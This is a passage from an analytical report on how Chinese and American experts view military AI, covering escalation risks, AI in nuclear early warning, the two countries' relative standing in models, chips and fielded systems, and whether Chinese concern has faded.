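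### Escalation, and AI as a remedy

In a separate review of more than 50 Chinese articles, Bresnick found that nearly every author who discussed escalation thought AI would make it harder to control. They feared that combat would become too fast, and that commanders would delegate decisions to machines, which would then do something unexpected. Some thought competition to develop military AI could lead countries to deploy it before testing it properly. Western critics of racing make the same argument, but the Chinese authors mostly work for the PLA or the Chinese defence industry.

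These scholars' view conflicts with official Chinese thinking. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation could help achieve political goals. Chinese strategists have generally been confident that planning and technology can keep a conventional war limited, though they are less confident about nuclear war. Bresnick saw no sign that Beijing was about to change its approach. The worst outcome would be for commanders to field the systems that worry these scholars while still believing they can keep a war limited.

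Other Chinese authors think AI could help China manage a crisis. Richter describes proposals to use it in early warning, where it could sort incoming data, separate false alarms from real ones and give leaders more time. It could also suggest ways to respond. The Pentagon believes that China is building sensors that would let it launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands. Catching false alarms would then matter more, because they would be far more dangerous than they are for a country that waits until one does.

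Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes one such proposal from 2021, in which three Chinese experts suggested combining several scans of an object to reduce false alarms. For example, if one scan in 100 falsely showed a missile and the errors were independent, three scans in a row would all be wrong only once in a million. But if the same fault affected every scan, repeating them would hardly help.

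Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability can survive AI, partly because nuclear powers harden and hide their forces and keep more than they need. This is hard to reconcile with the near-unanimity in Bresnick's review. The difference may arise because Yuan and Bresnick were answering different questions, since an expert can expect a crisis to be harder to control and still think that a first strike would fail.

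Chinese authors' judgement of an AI technology also depends somewhat on who has it. Richter reports that Chinese analysts have discussed cheap underwater drones that could watch the narrow waters through which missile submarines must pass, and follow the submarines from there. Chinese authors fear the same ability in American hands.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

China's position varies by capability, and in frontier models it is only slightly behind. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* puts Chinese open models roughly three to six months behind the best American ones, and cites a broader estimate of closer to seven months from the research group Epoch AI. DeepSeek was about four months behind in January 2025, so the gap has not obviously narrowed. If progress is speeding up, the same lag in months now means a larger difference in ability. These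 comparisons exclude models that either country keeps private.

The United States has a clearer lead in chips. Astral Codex Ten estimated that it had ten times as much computing power as China. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American processors. The PLA would have less reason to seek foreign chips if it could get equally good ones at home.

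The AI that each country's armed forces use is much harder to compare. The United States has used its systems in combat, most recently in its strikes with Israel against Iran, which Yuan cites as an example of how deeply AI has entered military operations. China displayed uncrewed "intelligent" forces at a parade in September 2025, and PLA units report using AI to run their warehouses. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines, and no evidence of concrete applications.

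Welch and colleagues also found little evidence of actual use in published research on "kill webs", networks that offer several routes from finding a target to striking it. The closest they found was simulation, apart from a brief statement by the Chinese defence ministry about recent exercises. But they caution that statements by the Pentagon and US Space Force leaders suggest China has made more progress than its publications show. Yuan judges that China has yet to overtake the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

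The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. On that view, China's slight lag in models should barely concern its strategists. A short lead could matter more if Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release works as intended, because the American armed forces would then benefit from the lead before it disappeared.

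### Whether the concern has faded

Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications from 2024 and early 2025 contained little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control, whereas earlier studies had found a great deal of concern about both. This difference does not by itself show that Chinese experts became less worried as their country caught up.

The difference in samples is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Automatica Sinica*, whose contributors are engineers, whereas Bresnick searched for articles about deterrence and strategic stability. Wang and colleagues also suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested in these risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians. Some civilians do discuss them, as in the AI safety framework that China's internet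 regulator published in September 2025.

Other recent work finds that the concern continues. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Chinese experts warn of escalation, arms races and weakened nuclear deterrence while China pursues capabilities similar to America's. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* describes fears that AI will speed up crises and could even trigger a nuclear crisis. Richter cites a March 2025 article arguing that American use of AI in nuclear command would lead China to make its own nuclear forces more mobile and better able to get through defences. But surveys like these often mix old and new articles. Yuan's references run from 2017 to 2026, so the survey's findings don't show whether the concern is growing or shrinking.

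Even the articles that Wang and colleagues collected include a traditional complaint about American power. In 2024 Shi Haiming and colleagues, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, warned that a "hegemonic country" would intervene abroad more readily once it had working autonomous weapons.

There are also hints of growing confidence. In 2017 Wang Li wanted China to avoid a "huge generation gap" with its rivals. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, also of the National University of Defense Technology, described a strategy for creating a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries. But these are only two quotations, and General Liu was already talking about overtaking in 2017. Welch and colleagues found in 2026 that Chinese researchers still used American capabilities as their reference point and assumed that the PLA must be able to strike faster than the Americans.

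The prediction that concern will fade remains largely untested. The gap between US and Chinese models has changed little since early 2025, nobody outside the two governments can measure the gap in fielded systems, and these researchers did not run the same search on successive years. If China's smaller nuclear force is the main cause of the concern, much of it would remain even if the AI gap closed. Beijing would then feel safer mainly by adding and hiding warheads, which would alarm Washington.

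### American concern about China

Americans are concerned even though most Chinese accounts put the United States ahead, which counts against relative position as the explanation for concern. Zeng describes a popular belief in Washington that China has already won the AI race. A researcher interviewed by Lawfare kept hearing in Washington that China cared less than the United States about the risks of AI. Not quite satisfied with the reasons people gave, the researcher spent about six months reading Chinese journals to investigate.

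Americans also call for speed, as the National Security Commission on AI did in 2021, and worry about their own systems, as Amodei did in the dispute over autonomous weapons. Apart from the fears that come from China's smaller nuclear force, American concern looks much like Chinese concern, combining alarm about the rival, doubts about the technology at home and a determination to press on. A country therefore doesn't have to be behind to have these worries.

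However, a country may take more risks simply because it believes it is behind. Bresnick contrasts American experts, who increasingly fear that China has overtaken the United States, with Chinese experts, who think the United States is ahead. They cannot both be right about the same capability, though each group may be thinking of the areas where its own country is weakest. As long as each side believes it is behind, neither will think it has enough of a lead to take time for testing.
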